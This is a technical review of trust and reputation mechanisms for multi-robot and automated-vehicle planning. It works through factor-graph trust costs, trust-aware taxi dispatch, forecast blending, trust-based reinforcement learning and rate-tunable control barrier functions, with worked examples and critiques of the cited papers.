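Agents can build shared reputation scores without a central authority. *A Formal Framework for Modeling Trust and Reputation in Collective Adaptive Systems* (Aldini, 2016) describes EigenTrust, a method from file-sharing networks. Each agent weights its neighbours' opinions by its own trust in them, then adds the opinions of their neighbours, and so on. After enough rounds, all agents reach the same scores. Each agent benefits from the experience of the whole network, but a group of colluding agents that praise each other can distort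 the scores for everyone if agents outside the group trust some of its members.

Records can also describe places instead of agents. *Trust as a Field* (Islam, 2026) averages the scores of nearby vehicles to give every point on a road a trust value. In a simulated traffic jam, one untrusted vehicle created a lasting patch of low trust around it. Such a map could warn a car before it met any of the vehicles there, but it would also make honest vehicles in the same jam look less trustworthy.

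An authority's score and a private record work well together because A can use the score as its base rate. Jøsang and Haller point out that the weight of the prior, which is 2 in the formulas above, can be larger when the prior represents information from another reputation system. Suppose the authority gives B a score of 0.9. If A treats this as worth two observations, B's two passes and two failures lower the score to 0.63. If A treats it as worth ten, the score is still 0.79, and A will need to see many more failures before it stops relying on B.

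## Turning distrust into a cost when planning a path

A trust score has no effect until it changes what robot A does. Path planners usually add up costs for each possible path, such as those for sharp turns or closeness to a wall, and choose the path with the lowest total, so an obvious way to use distrust is to add another cost. Akbari and colleagues do this in their model of four robots at an intersection, which puts trust costs in the same formula as the ordinary planning costs.

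### Planning as a search for the most probable path

The model is a factor graph, a diagram of unknown quantities and the functions (factors) that connect them. The unknowns are the robot's states (its positions and velocities) at a limited number of moments along its trajectory. Each factor has a high value for states that meet some requirement and a low value for states that don't. An obstacle factor involves only one state, while a smoothness factor connects successive states.

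Multiplying all the factors gives a number proportional to the probability of the whole trajectory:

P(θ | e) ∝ P(θ) × L(e | θ)

θ is the trajectory and e stands for the events the robot should bring about, such as avoiding a collision. The prior, P(θ), is the probability of the trajectory before the planner considers those events. The likelihood, L(e | θ), is the probability of the events if the robot follows that trajectory. The planner treats the events as if they had already happened and looks for the trajectory that most probably led to them. This is maximum a posteriori estimation.

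Each factor has the form exp(−½x²), where x is the size of a violation divided by a scale that the designer chooses. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum of costs, each equal to ½x², so the most probable trajectory has the lowest total cost. A smaller scale makes the planner apply the requirement more strictly. For example, a violation of 0.05 m has a cost of 0.5 if the scale is 0.05 m and 2 if the scale is 0.025 m.

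### The prior and the obstacle cost

The prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole trajectories. Its mean μ is the path the robot would take if nothing were in the way. Its covariance K describes how far the robot may stray from that path and how closely deviations at different times are related. The cost of a trajectory θ is ½‖θ − μ‖²_K, half its squared deviation from the mean, scaled by K.

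Because K correlates deviations at neighbouring moments, a gentle bend costs less than a zigzag of the same width. Suppose deviations at two successive moments each have a standard deviation of 0.05 m and a correlation of 0.8. Being 0.05 m to the left at both moments costs 0.56, while being 0.05 m to the left and then 0.05 m to the right costs 5.

For obstacles, the planner uses a hinge cost, which is zero until the robot comes too close and then rises:

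- if the distance d is greater than the margin ε, the hinge is 0
- otherwise, the hinge is ε − d

The planner divides the hinge by its scale, squares the result and halves it. It reads the distance to the nearest obstacle from a map. Distances inside an obstacle are negative, so a path through a wall gets an even larger penalty than a path that touches one.

### The three factors between robots

Three further factors depend on the trajectories of two robots at once.

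**Proximity.** This is the same hinge, with d as the distance between the two robots and ε as the clearance margin.

The planner's consistency term penalises differences between the robots' accelerations, each calculated from two successive states. Akbari and colleagues interpret similar behaviour in the same situation as a sign of cooperation. This is questionable at an intersection, where one robot often has to brake so that another can keep its speed. If A brakes at 0.5 m/s² to let B through, it incurs a consistency penalty that it could avoid by not braking. If B drives erratically because of a fault, A could reduce the penalty by copying B.

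The **transparency** factor measures the discrepancy between A's belief about B and what B reports. The paper's notation is confusing because it compares A's belief about B's position with B's belief about A's position, which are the positions of two different robots. The surrounding text makes clear that A's belief should be compared with B's report.

### The objective and how to solve it

The complete objective is

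θ* = argmin { ‖θ − μ‖² + ‖h‖² + ½ Σ ‖g₁‖² + ½ Σ ‖g₂‖² + ½ Σ ‖g₃‖² }

where h is the obstacle hinge, and g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the costs for proximity, consistency and transparency. Each squared term includes its own scale, and the sums run over the other robots. Multiplying the factors would put ½ in front of every term, not only the last three. The difference is harmless, since a designer can compensate for it by changing the scales.

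The hinges and distances make the problem nonlinear, so the planner solves it in repeated steps with the Gauss-Newton method.

1. It starts with a guess, such as the mean trajectory.
2. It replaces each quantity inside the squares with a straight-line approximation that is accurate near the guess.
3. This turns the objective into ‖Aθ − b‖², where the matrix A holds the slopes and the vector b holds the constants. The planner finds the minimum by solving a system of linear equations.
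4. It uses the result as the next guess and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the trajectory stops changing.

Each factor involves only a few states, so most entries in the matrix are zero and the equations are quick to solve. But the method searches only near its starting guess. If robot A's first guess passes behind B, the planner will usually improve that path without finding a better one that passes in front.

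### Why the transparency term can't change the path

A can reduce its proximity cost by moving away from B, and its consistency cost by changing its acceleration. It can't reduce the transparency cost, because A's path doesn't affect the difference between what B reported and where A believes B to be.

At second 4, B reported 4.0 m and A observed 4.8 m. With a scale of 0.1 m, the transparency cost is ½ × 8² = 32. Suppose A's other cost terms total 1 for waiting and 3 for crossing first. Adding 32 to both gives 33 and 35, so waiting still has the lower cost, by 2. The difference would also be 2 if the discrepancy were zero or ten times as large.

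The term is no longer constant if the planner also estimates B's trajectory in the same optimisation. But the planner could then lower the cost by moving its estimate towards B's report, which is the opposite of what A needs if the report is false. A designer could limit this by giving doubtful reports a large scale, so that they have little influence on the estimate. The factor would then help A estimate where B is, but it still wouldn't penalise A for going near a peer it doubts.

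Akbari and colleagues recognise that transparency works differently from the other factors. They write that an agent should respond to a discrepancy by adjusting its thresholds, and in their tests they calculate each robot's transparency and extend the clearance margin around robots with false data. Transparency therefore affects the path only through the margin, and the transparency sum could be deleted from the objective without changing any path. The planner needs the transparency level before it starts, and the optimisation returns only a trajectory, so contrary to the paper's description, the optimisation doesn't evaluate trust and plan the path together.

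### What a wider margin does

Suppose A's preferred path leaves a 0.15 m gap to B, and the proximity hinge and A's preference for its original path both have a scale of 0.05 m. For simplicity, only the gap at the closest moment matters.

| Clearance margin | Hinge at a gap of 0.15 m | Cost of keeping that gap | Cheapest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0 | 0 | 0.15 m |
| 0.20 m | 0.05 m | 0.5 | 0.175 m |
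| 0.30 m | 0.15 m | 4.5 | 0.225 m |

At a margin of 0.10 m, the path has zero proximity cost however little A trusts B. Multiplying that cost by ten in response to distrust would still give zero. The wider margin makes the cost positive, so A has a reason to move.

But A doesn't move all the way to the new margin, because more clearance also takes it further from its preferred path. At a margin of 0.20 m, the two penalties balance halfway, at 0.175 m. With a hinge scale of 0.02 m, the gap with the lowest total penalty would be 0.193 m. A designer who needs at least 0.20 m must make it a strict constraint or set the margin higher than the required distance.

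A should also measure the gap from its own belief about B's position, and use the wider margin to allow for the uncertainty in that belief. The agents in the model base their decisions on the trajectories they share. If A measured from B's reported position at second 4, a margin of 0.20 m would be useless, because B is 0.8 m from that position.

### The simulated intersection

Akbari and colleagues tested the three factors separately with the four simulated robots. Without factors between robots, the red and blue robots' paths came closer than the required 10 cm. With the proximity factor, all the robots stayed at least that far apart. This shows that the collision avoidance works, but it is little evidence about trust, since nothing in the first planner kept the robots apart.

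To test consistency, Akbari and colleagues compared how the robots' velocities changed with and without that factor. They report about 15% inconsistency in acceleration when they left it out, but they don't define the percentage or show that more similar accelerations made the crossing safer.

In the transparency test, the green robot's data was 40% false. The other robots then planned paths further away from it, and their minimum distances to it nearly doubled. A wider margin should increase these distances, but the size of the increase is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't explain what "40%" means. The robot might have sent false positions 40% of the time, or positions that were wrong by 40% of some distance.

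The comparison is also unclear. One figure caption describes the baseline as a run in which transparency wasn't an issue, which suggests that the green robot was honest. According to another, the planner did not consider the transparency factor, so the robot may have sent the same false data without any response from the others.

### The laboratory test

The group then ran the planner on four small cars, which shared their trajectories over Wi-Fi. A motion-capture system, which tracks objects precisely with cameras, measured the cars' positions. All four cars turned left across the same intersection, and 40% of the information the red car sent was false. The table gives the minimum distance between each pair of cars, presumably in metres. The other cars kept further away from car 1.

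| Pair | Scenario A | Scenario B, wider margins |
|---|---|---|
| Cars 1 and 2 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Cars 1 and 3 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Cars 1 and 4 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Cars 2 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Cars 2 and 4 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Cars 3 and 4 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

Car 1's average minimum distance to the others rose from 0.23 to 0.44. The average for the other three pairs fell from 0.38 to 0.33, and two of those pairs came closer together. The smallest distance in the group also fell, from 0.20 to 0.18, and in scenario B it was between two cars that nobody doubted.

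An intersection has limited space, so cars that move away from one neighbour may move towards another. If giving a distrusted car a wider margin regularly pushes honest cars closer together, it could move the risk instead of reducing it. A planner could check for this by comparing the smallest gap in the group before and after it widens a margin. But with only one set of distances for each scenario, the changes in spacing among the honest cars could be due to chance.

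Akbari and colleagues don't give crossing times either. The left turns of cars 1 and 3 have to cross, so the shortest distance between their paths must be zero, and the distances in the table must be between the cars' positions at the same moment. The cars could therefore have stayed farther apart by waiting as well as by steering, and the test doesn't show how much delay this caused.

As in the simulation, the baseline is uncertain. The text says that the red car gave false information in both scenarios, but also that all the cars were honest at first, so scenario A might be the honest run.

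The larger limitation is that both tests assumed full knowledge of the surroundings. In the laboratory, cameras could measure every car's position, so false positions were easy to detect. Akbari and colleagues leave partial observation to future work. They also give no formula for how much to widen the margin for a given discrepancy. *Trust Establishment for the Role-Based Collaborative Multi-Robot Systems* (2023), which used a similar factor graph at intersections and in narrow hallways, defined trust as a value from 0 to 1. The 2024 model doesn't connect such a value to a margin, and the group does not appear to have published a follow-up that does.

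### Leaving a distrusted peer out of the plan

A planner can also respond to distrust by excluding the peer. Francos, Garces and colleagues tested this in a simulated taxi service based on real demand in San Francisco (*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, 2026). A central server assigned customers to 35 honest taxis and a varying number of attackers. Each attacker falsely reported that it was at a customer's pickup point to be assigned that customer, then didn't pick the customer up.

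The server used a method called rollout, which simulated the next ten minutes or more for each possible assignment under many random patterns of demand, and chose the assignment with the lowest expected cost. The simulations assumed that every taxi would follow its instructions, so an undetected attacker counted as a useful taxi and the server's plans depended on pickups that never happened. Rollout could then do worse than the simpler assignment rule it was supposed to improve.

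To prevent this, the server classified each taxi as cooperative, suspect or adversarial, using both satellite-positioning signals and a record of completed pickups, expired requests and reassignments. Before planning, it removed the adversarial taxis but kept the suspects, since removing an honest taxi would waste capacity. Francos and colleagues point out that trust changes which agents are included in the plan, but not the objective.

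The positioning signals exposed some attackers early but became less useful when attackers kept their false positions close to the true ones. The service record took longer to expose attackers, but it didn't depend on how far the false positions were from the true ones. Using both gave the lowest costs. Once the server had removed the attackers, the backlog of customers shrank and rollout could again match or beat the simpler rule, at least when it planned far enough ahead.

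Francos and colleagues also report that a single attacker can destabilise an otherwise stable fleet. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because their cost includes every request cancelled since the start. If cancellations continue at any steady rate, however low, the total grows without limit and the fleet counts as unstable.

*Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) uses a stricter rule, in which a robot distrusts every incoming communication link by default. The robot collects trust values between 0 and 1 for each link, calculates a confidence interval from them, and accepts the link only when the lower end of the interval is above 1/2. If a link's values average 0.75, the robot would need about 30 of them to accept the link using a standard 95% interval (Hoeffding's). The rule needs an interval that stays valid however often the robot checks it, which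 generally takes more values. The rule protects the robot from unfamiliar peers, but it may take too long for two cars that meet once at a junction.

The taxi service can exclude a distrusted taxi because the server can give the customer to another one. At an intersection, B is also an obstacle, and a planner that deleted B from its factor graph could choose a path that hits B. A can stop relying on the plans B reports, but it still has to avoid B.

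Losing a peer's messages can be dangerous if nothing replaces them. *Distributing Collaborative Multi-Robot Planning with Gaussian Belief Propagation* (2022) also uses a factor graph, but each robot solves its own part and exchanges messages with its neighbours. In a simulation with 21 robots, each robot missed the messages from a random share of its neighbours at every time step. As that share increased, the robots took longer to reach their goals. Collisions began at lower loss rates when the robots started at 15 m/s instead of 10 m/s, because they had less time to react. A robot that ignores a distrusted neighbour would face the same problem unless it could track that neighbour with its own sensors.

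### Blending two forecasts

Instead of accepting or rejecting a forecast completely, a planner can reduce its weight. Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen (2025), in *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*, did this for a neural network that predicts the paths of other cars. They were judging the network's reliability, not a peer's honesty, but the same formula could apply to reports:

traffic cost = ω × cost under the forecast + (1 − ω) × cost under a fallback

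The fallback assumes each car keeps its current speed and steering. The weight ω is based on 2 / (1 + eᵈ), where d is the average distance between recent forecasts and the cars' actual positions. This expression is 1 for a perfect forecast and approaches 0 as the error grows. The planner also mixes in a quarter of the previous weight so that ω changes less abruptly.

Suppose a path has a cost of 0 for A if B follows its report and 0.5 if B keeps its current speed. Without the smoothing, a discrepancy of 0.4 m gives a weight of 0.80, so the path's cost is 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10. At 0.8 m, the weight drops to 0.62 and the cost rises to 0.19. Unlike the transparency term, this cost depends on A's path, so distrust can change which path has the lowest cost.

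Ullrich and colleagues compared 144 simulated drives without the method to 720 with it. Drives continued after a crash, so one drive could have several. The average number of crashes per drive fell from 1.74 to 1.06, and the share of drives without a crash rose from 36% to 51%. The cars covered about the same distance, so they didn't gain safety simply by driving more slowly.

It is less clear that the reliability estimate produced the improvement, because the study did not compare it with a fixed blend, such as half forecast and half fallback. Considering a second forecast might alone prevent many of the crashes. Varying the period used to measure the error from 1 to 30 time steps also made no significant difference.

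The printed formula for the error may make the weight too high. The network predicts six possible paths for each car, with a confidence for each. The formula weights the errors by these confidences and then divides by six. If the confidences add up to one, an average error of 3 m counts as only 0.5 m, and the weight is 0.76 instead of 0.09.

To use the method for peers, A would need a separate weight for each one. Ullrich and colleagues average the error over all nearby cars, which makes sense for judging one network but would make a single dishonest car hard to detect among many honest ones. A might also prefer the higher of the two costs to their weighted average. Averaging gives a dangerous path a low cost if the danger seems unlikely, which may be acceptable when the danger is a small loss of comfort but not when it is a serious crash.

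### Learning to cooperate with trusted cars

The planners described so far use costs that a designer wrote. In reinforcement learning, a car instead learns a driving policy by trial and error, guided by a reward. *Trust-MARL* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to automated cars at a motorway on-ramp, where some of the other cars have human drivers, and makes the reward depend on trust.

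Each car's reward combines its own interests with those of its neighbours:

reward = (1 − λ) × own reward + λ × neighbours' average reward

A car's own reward falls when it follows too closely, changes its acceleration abruptly or departs from its desired speed. The average of the neighbours' rewards gives more weight to neighbours the car trusts more. The cooperation factor λ is (T − 0.4) / 0.6, limited to between 0 and 1, where T is the car's trust in the neighbour. T starts at 0.5. After each interaction, the car multiplies T by 0.4, then adds 0.6 if the neighbour's action helped the car achieve its goal.

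| Neighbour's action | Trust | Cooperation factor |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Helpful | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Helpful | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Unhelpful | 0.37 | 0 |
| Helpful | 0.75 | 0.58 |

With these settings, the car in effect responds to its neighbour's latest action, and the earlier record hardly matters. One unhelpful action always reduces trust to 0.4 or less, even after a thousand helpful ones, and the cooperation factor becomes zero. One helpful action always raises trust to at least 0.6.

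Trust here also measures helpfulness rather than reliability. A neighbour loses trust when it doesn't yield, even if it honestly announced that it wouldn't, and gains trust when it happens to leave a gap, even if it lied about its plans.

Lower trust makes the reward more selfish but leaves the safe distance at 4 m for every neighbour. That distance has little weight in the reward. Following at less than 4 m lowers the reward by 1 point, the same as driving 1 m/s below the desired speed. However, Pan and colleagues describe a separate rule that lets a car respond to low trust defensively, for instance by staying in its lane.

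In the densest simulated traffic, with only automated cars, the method had a collision rate of 2.5%, compared with 5.2% for a rule-based method and 4% for a learning method without cooperation. Average travel time was 700 seconds, against 780 with the rule-based method.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of trust, because the methods differ in several ways. Pan and colleagues tried to isolate it by testing the system without one or two of its three main components, but the results are contradictory. The table lists percentage reductions relative to the rule-based method, and the complete system's are the smallest. It reduced travel time by 3.8%, compared with 4.9% for the same system without trust. In the text, Pan and colleagues interpret the 1.2% for collisions as the remaining rate, which would make the complete system the safest, but they interpret the figures for travel time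 and comfort as reductions. On that reading, adding trust made travel time and comfort worse. They leave deceptive agents that exploit the trust mechanism to future work.

### Planning to earn a driver's trust

A planner's objective can also include the trust that others have in the car it controls. In *TGLD*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied an automated car that had to merge in front of a human driver. The car's payoff includes safety, speed, comfort and a trust term with two parts. One is the probability that the driver behind will respond favourably to the car's manoeuvre. The other is the car's predictability, measured as the difference in probability between its most likely action and its second most likely. Both depend on what the car does, so the trust term can directly change its path.

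The researchers tested the planner with 36 people in a driving simulator. It drove faster than a version that ignored trust, at about 13 to 15 m/s instead of 11 to 13, and more smoothly. This made it more efficient and comfortable, but not measurably safer, because the smallest time gap to the human driver's car did not change significantly.

The planner also estimates how much the driver trusts it. It predicts many possible movements of the driver's car, labels each as forward, backward or uncertain, and defines trust as the share labelled forward or backward. This formula measures the wrong thing, because it gives a high score both to a driver who clearly slows down to make room and to one who clearly speeds up to close the gap.

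## Adjusting safety margins to a peer's record

In the planner by Akbari and colleagues, distrust changes a robot's path only by widening its clearance margin, and they give no formula for the increase. Robot A could set this margin from robot B's trust score. It could also adjust how fast it may approach B, or the score below which it stops relying on B's plans.

### A simple rule for the margin

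The following rule is only an illustration:

margin = 0.10 × (1 + 2 × (1 − trust)) metres

A uses its normal margin of 0.10 m when it has full trust in a peer and 0.30 m when it has no trust. The table applies this rule to B's trust score, calculated without forgetting.

| B's record | Trust score | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| No checks yet | 0.50 | 0.20 m |
| 1 pass | 0.67 | 0.17 m |
| 2 passes | 0.75 | 0.15 m |
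| 2 passes, 1 failure | 0.60 | 0.18 m |
| 2 passes, 2 failures | 0.50 | 0.20 m |

By second 4, A keeps the same distance from B as it would from an unknown agent, although B is 0.8 m ahead of its reported position.

The lower limit of 0.10 m may be too small even for a perfectly honest peer. A's camera measurements have a standard deviation of 0.08 m whether or not B is honest, so about one time in ten B is more than 0.10 m closer than it appears. A safer rule would set the lower limit from A's own measurement errors and use the trust score only to add to it.

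The margin's upper limit depends on the available space. Suppose A and B, each 0.20 m wide, meet in a corridor 0.65 m wide. Ignoring clearance to the walls, the most space they can leave between them is 0.25 m, so A can't pass B if B's score is below 0.25. Capping the margin at 0.25 m would keep the route open, but A would then pass close to a robot it has good reason to avoid. Waiting or taking another route may be better.

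A also has to decide how quickly the margin may change. If it jumps from 0.10 to 0.30 m while B is 0.12 m away, A may brake or swerve abruptly, without warning to the robots behind it. If it widens too slowly, the extra distance comes too late. A common-sense compromise is to widen the margin at once when B is far away, widen it gradually when B is near, and always narrow it slowly. But if A already counts each failure as three in the trust score, narrowing the margin slowly as well penalizes an honest peer twice for the same false alarm.

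### When to stop cooperating and when to resume

A fixed cut-off can be much harsher on honest peers than a gradual rule. Suppose A uses a forgetting factor of 0.9 and crosses B's path only while B's score is at least 0.9. A peer that has passed every check scores 0.92. One false alarm lowers this to 0.83, and the peer then needs 16 passes in a row to qualify again. If one in 20 checks gives a false alarm, an honest peer would qualify less than half the time. Under the margin rule, the same false alarm would widen the margin by only 1.7 cm.

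Separate limits for losing and regaining trust reduce this problem. For example, A could start cooperating at a score of 0.9 and continue until the score falls below 0.75. A reliable peer's score falls to 0.83 after one failure, 0.76 after two in a row and 0.69 after three, so A stops cooperating only after the third. The peer then needs 25 passes in a row to return to 0.9.

The gap between the limits also helps an attacker who takes over a reliable robot. At one check a second, A would keep relying on that robot for three seconds. A therefore needs a rule that overrides the score when any single discrepancy is large enough to be dangerous, such as B's 0.8 m.

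A must keep checking a peer's reports even while it isn't cooperating with that peer, as *CATS* does for untrusted vehicles. Otherwise, the peer's score can never recover.

### Limiting the approach rate

Instead of changing how close A may come to B, a designer can change how fast A may get there. Control barrier functions provide a way to do this. As Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, explain, a barrier function h is positive inside the set of safe states, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For two robots, h could be the distance between them minus the required 0.10 m. The controller then has to satisfy

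rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is the rate parameter. Garg and colleagues allow more general functions of h on the right-hand side, but this linear one is the simplest.

The condition lets the robots approach each other quickly when far apart and forces them to slow down as they get closer. If h starts at h₀, it can't fall below h₀ × e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it never reaches zero. The table shows the highest permitted closing speed.

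| Distance beyond the required minimum | α = 0.4 | α = 0.8 | α = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.80 m/s | 2.40 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.40 m/s | 1.20 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.04 m/s | 0.08 m/s | 0.24 m/s |

At each moment, the controller computes how A would move towards its goal if no peers were present. It then makes the smallest change to that movement that satisfies the condition for every peer. The condition is a strict constraint, whereas A can accept a higher hinge cost in exchange for a shorter path.

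In theory, A stays safe with any positive rate, but its brakes limit how high the rate can be. A robot that follows the permitted speed exactly has to decelerate at α² × h. At h = 0.5 m, that is 0.32 m/s² for a rate of 0.8 and 2.9 m/s² for a rate of 2.4, so tripling the rate requires nine times the braking. A robot that can brake at only 1 m/s² shouldn't use a rate above about 1.4 at that distance.

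### Calculating trust from a peer's movement

In *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou, 2022), each robot adapts a separate barrier function rate for each peer. The trust value depends on how a peer moves, not on whether its reports are true. A peer that keeps out of the way gains trust even if it lies about its plans, and one that won't give way may lose trust even if it announced this beforehand.

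The calculation starts by splitting the change in h into the part A causes and the part B causes. A first finds the fastest it could retreat from B while still respecting its constraints towards everyone else. Adding this speed to the permitted closing speed gives the fastest approach by B that A could still cope with. B's safety margin, d, is the amount by which B stays below this limit:

d = α × h + A's fastest retreat − B's approach speed

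(The 2022 paper prints the general version of this difference with the sign reversed, but the explanation beside it makes the meaning clear.)

Suppose B is 0.5 m beyond the required minimum, the rate is 0.8 and A can retreat at 0.3 m/s. B may then approach at up to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.7 m/s. If it approaches at 0.15 m/s, its margin is 0.55 m/s.

The **safety score** converts the margin d to a number between 0 and 1. Parwana and colleagues suggest tanh(β × d), which is 0 when the margin is 0 and approaches 1 as the margin grows. The designer chooses the scale β. With β = 2, a margin of 0.55 m/s gives a score of 0.8.

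The **direction score** compares B's actual direction with the one A expected. A measures both as angles from the safest direction, which here is directly away from A. A then divides the expected angle by the actual angle and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If A expected B to cross at 90° but B moves at 130°, partly towards A, the ratio is 0.69. Using tanh for the conversion gives a score of 0.6.

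A then compares the safety score with a required level:

- if the safety score is at or above the required level, trust = (safety score − required level) × direction score
- otherwise, trust = (safety score − required level) × (1 − direction score)

A good direction therefore increases trust in a peer that leaves enough margin and reduces distrust of one that doesn't. The table shows B moving in the same direction at two speeds, with a required level of 0.5.

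| B's speed | Approach speed | Margin | Safety score | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.55 m/s | 0.8 | 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.18 |
| 0.93 m/s | 0.60 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.2 | −0.3 × 0.4 = −0.12 |

The trust value does not depend on the peer's past behavior, but the rate parameter α does, because positive trust raises it over time and negative trust lowers it. Suppose α starts at 0.8 and changes each second by the trust value. After one second, a trust value of +0.18 raises α to 0.98, while a value of −0.12 lowers it to 0.68. At 0.5 m, the permitted closing speed then rises from 0.40 to 0.49 m/s or falls to 0.34 m/s.

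The rate also needs a lower limit, because falling by 0.12 per second would bring it to zero in under seven seconds. At a rate of zero, A must not let the distance shrink at all, and at a negative rate it has to keep backing away.

### When the trust value misleads

A distant peer, B, can gain trust while driving straight at A. If B is 5 m beyond the required minimum distance, a rate of 0.8 permits a closing speed of 4 m/s, so an approach at 1 m/s earns a safety score of almost 1. If the rate stayed at 0.8, A's trust in B would turn negative only when B was 1.2 m beyond the minimum. But B's good score raises the rate in the meantime, so trust turns negative even later.

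This is part of a feedback loop, because A uses α to calculate the margin that later changes α. When B approached at 0.60 m/s, A's trust in B was −0.12. If A's rate had been 1.2 instead of 0.8, the same movement would have given a safety score of 0.54 and slightly positive trust. At a rate of 0.6, the safety score would have been 0 and trust −0.20. Trust therefore rises more easily for peers that A already trusts, and distrust can likewise lead to more distrust.

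B's trust also depends on what other robots do, so it can change even when B behaves the same way. If robot C moves in behind A, A can no longer retreat at 0.3 m/s. B's margin at the slower speed then drops from 0.55 to 0.25 m/s, its safety score falls from 0.8 to 0.46, and its trust becomes slightly negative.

Another flaw in the direction score is that assuming the worst about B makes A more lenient. When A doesn't know where B is going, Parwana and colleagues suggest assuming that B is heading straight for A. The expected angle is then 180°, and no actual direction can be worse than that. B's movement at 130° would get a direction score of 0.88 instead of 0.6, and its trust would rise to +0.26 at the slower speed and −0.04 at the faster one. A also shouldn't take the expected direction from B's own report without checking it, because B could announce a collision course and get credit for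 moving in any other direction.

### What the theorems assume

Parwana and colleagues prove that A stays safe even while α changes, mainly because h is zero at the boundary. This makes −α × h zero there whatever the rate, so A can't move any closer under the condition. Trust can therefore change how quickly A nears the boundary without changing where the boundary is.

The theorem assumes that A has only one constraint, measures every robot's state perfectly and can carry out any movement the controller commands, however abrupt, which real motors and brakes cannot do.

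A small change in the robots' states must also not cause a sudden jump in how fast the rate changes. The formula from Parwana and colleagues meets this requirement where it switches between the two cases, because both give zero at the required level. Its slope changes there but its value doesn't jump, so the smoothing they suggest, out of concern that the formula breaks this rule, isn't necessary. A peer that stops is a more serious problem, because it no longer has a direction to score.

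Constraints from several peers may contradict each other. Suppose B approaches A from the left and C from the right, both at 0.5 m/s and both 0.5 m beyond the minimum distance. At a rate of 0.8, neither distance may shrink faster than 0.4 m/s, so A would have to move both right and left at 0.1 m/s at the same time. The problem is then *infeasible*, meaning that no movement satisfies every constraint. At a rate of 1.2, the limit is 0.6 m/s, so A can stand still.

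A second theorem is supposed to prevent this by setting a minimum for how fast each rate must change, but its proof adds the worst possible changes in the constraint where it should subtract them. Suppose a constraint has 0.2 m/s to spare, the robots' movements could use up 0.3 m/s in the next moment, and h is 0.5 m. The rate has to rise by at least 0.2 to guarantee a solution, but the printed formula would let it fall by as much as 1.0.

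Even with the sign corrected, the theorem would guarantee a solution only until h reaches zero. Parwana and colleagues acknowledge that a robot surrounded by attackers would have to keep raising its rates until a collision became unavoidable; the controller could keep finding solutions until the robot crashed.

A must also predict how much each peer's velocity could change before the next step. In the 2022 simulation, the robots assumed a change of at most 10% every 0.05 s. That worked for the simulation's smooth movements, but with this rule A would predict that a parked robot will never move, because 10% of zero is zero.

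### The later version

*Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (Parwana and Panagou, 2023) adds limits on what the motors and brakes can do, and extends the method to robots that control their acceleration instead of their speed. It also replaces the flawed minimum with a procedure that the robot repeats at every step.

1. It predicts the robots' states one step ahead.
2. It calculates the lowest rates for which some achievable movement satisfies all the constraints.
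3. For each peer, it uses the higher of this minimum and the rate that trust suggests.

Distrust can therefore lower a rate only as far as the situation allows. If A can't avoid a distrusted peer's rapid approach, it has to accept it. A may find more room later, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that a solution will exist then. Parwana and Panagou describe their methods for choosing rates as suboptimal and heuristic.

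One test of the procedure used no trust values. A simulated car travelled at 20 m/s, 100 m behind another at 10 m/s, and the car in front slowed down further for ten seconds. The following car had to stay at least 10 m behind it, with acceleration and braking limited to 0.4 g. With fixed rates, the controller could no longer find a solution before the 50-second test ended. With adaptive rates, it kept a safe distance throughout. One rate rose as the car approached its braking limit, then returned to its usual value of 0.7. Adaptive rates are evidently useful even when every vehicle is honest, so an improvement over fixed rates doesn't by itself show that the trust value works.

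### The simulation with a pursuer

In the 2022 simulation, three cooperative robots tried to drive straight ahead to their goals. Two indifferent robots crossed their paths without reacting to any other robot, and a pursuer chased one of the cooperative robots. Each cooperative robot started with a rate of 0.8 for every other robot and did not know which ones were dangerous.

With adaptive rates, all three robots reached their goals in time and stayed close to their straight paths. They strayed far from those paths and did not reach their goals when the rates were fixed at 0.8. The adaptive robots came closer to the others but never crossed the safety boundary.

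The fixed rate of 0.8 may simply have been too cautious, and a higher fixed rate might have worked just as well. Parwana and Panagou address this possibility in *Adversary-CBF*, the published code for the simulation, with an animated run at a constant rate about three times as high, but they give no figures for it. In a similar scenario in the later version, fixed rates of 0.8 made the controller infeasible. Fixed rates of 2.0 and 0.8, chosen with knowledge of which robots were which, kept the robots too far from the others to reach their goals. These results are better evidence for adaptation, though they come from single runs rather than many random scenarios.

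The robots also had more information than "unknown identities" suggests. In the later simulation, each robot expected its cooperative companions to drive along one axis and all other robots to drive along the other. These expectations already distinguished the companions from the other robots, and they were correct for the companions and the indifferent robots.

The trust values also didn't identify the pursuer reliably. In the 2022 run, the robot being chased trusted the pursuer at first. Parwana and colleagues explain that a rate of 0.8 was already very cautious, so relaxing it a little did no harm. In the later run, the chased robot at first distrusted its two cooperative companions because they seemed to be moving towards it. It later trusted the pursuer, which slowed down as it got closer. Parwana and Panagou state that they aim only to make the robot respond suitably to each peer's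 movement, not to classify intentions. The results fit that more modest aim, but the trust values are not a sound basis for deciding which robots to expel from a group.

The 2022 paper gives the required level in its simulation as 1.0, which can't be right. The paper defines that level as strictly between 0 and 1, and its safety score, tanh(d), is always below 1. With a required level of 1.0, trust could never be positive and so could never raise the rates, yet the paper's graphs show positive trust and rising rates. The later version also defines the level as between 0 and 1, but neither it nor the description of the code gives the value used in the simulation. The value behind the published results is therefore unknown, and anyone who wants to reproduce them should try several.

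### Widening a normal margin or relaxing a cautious one

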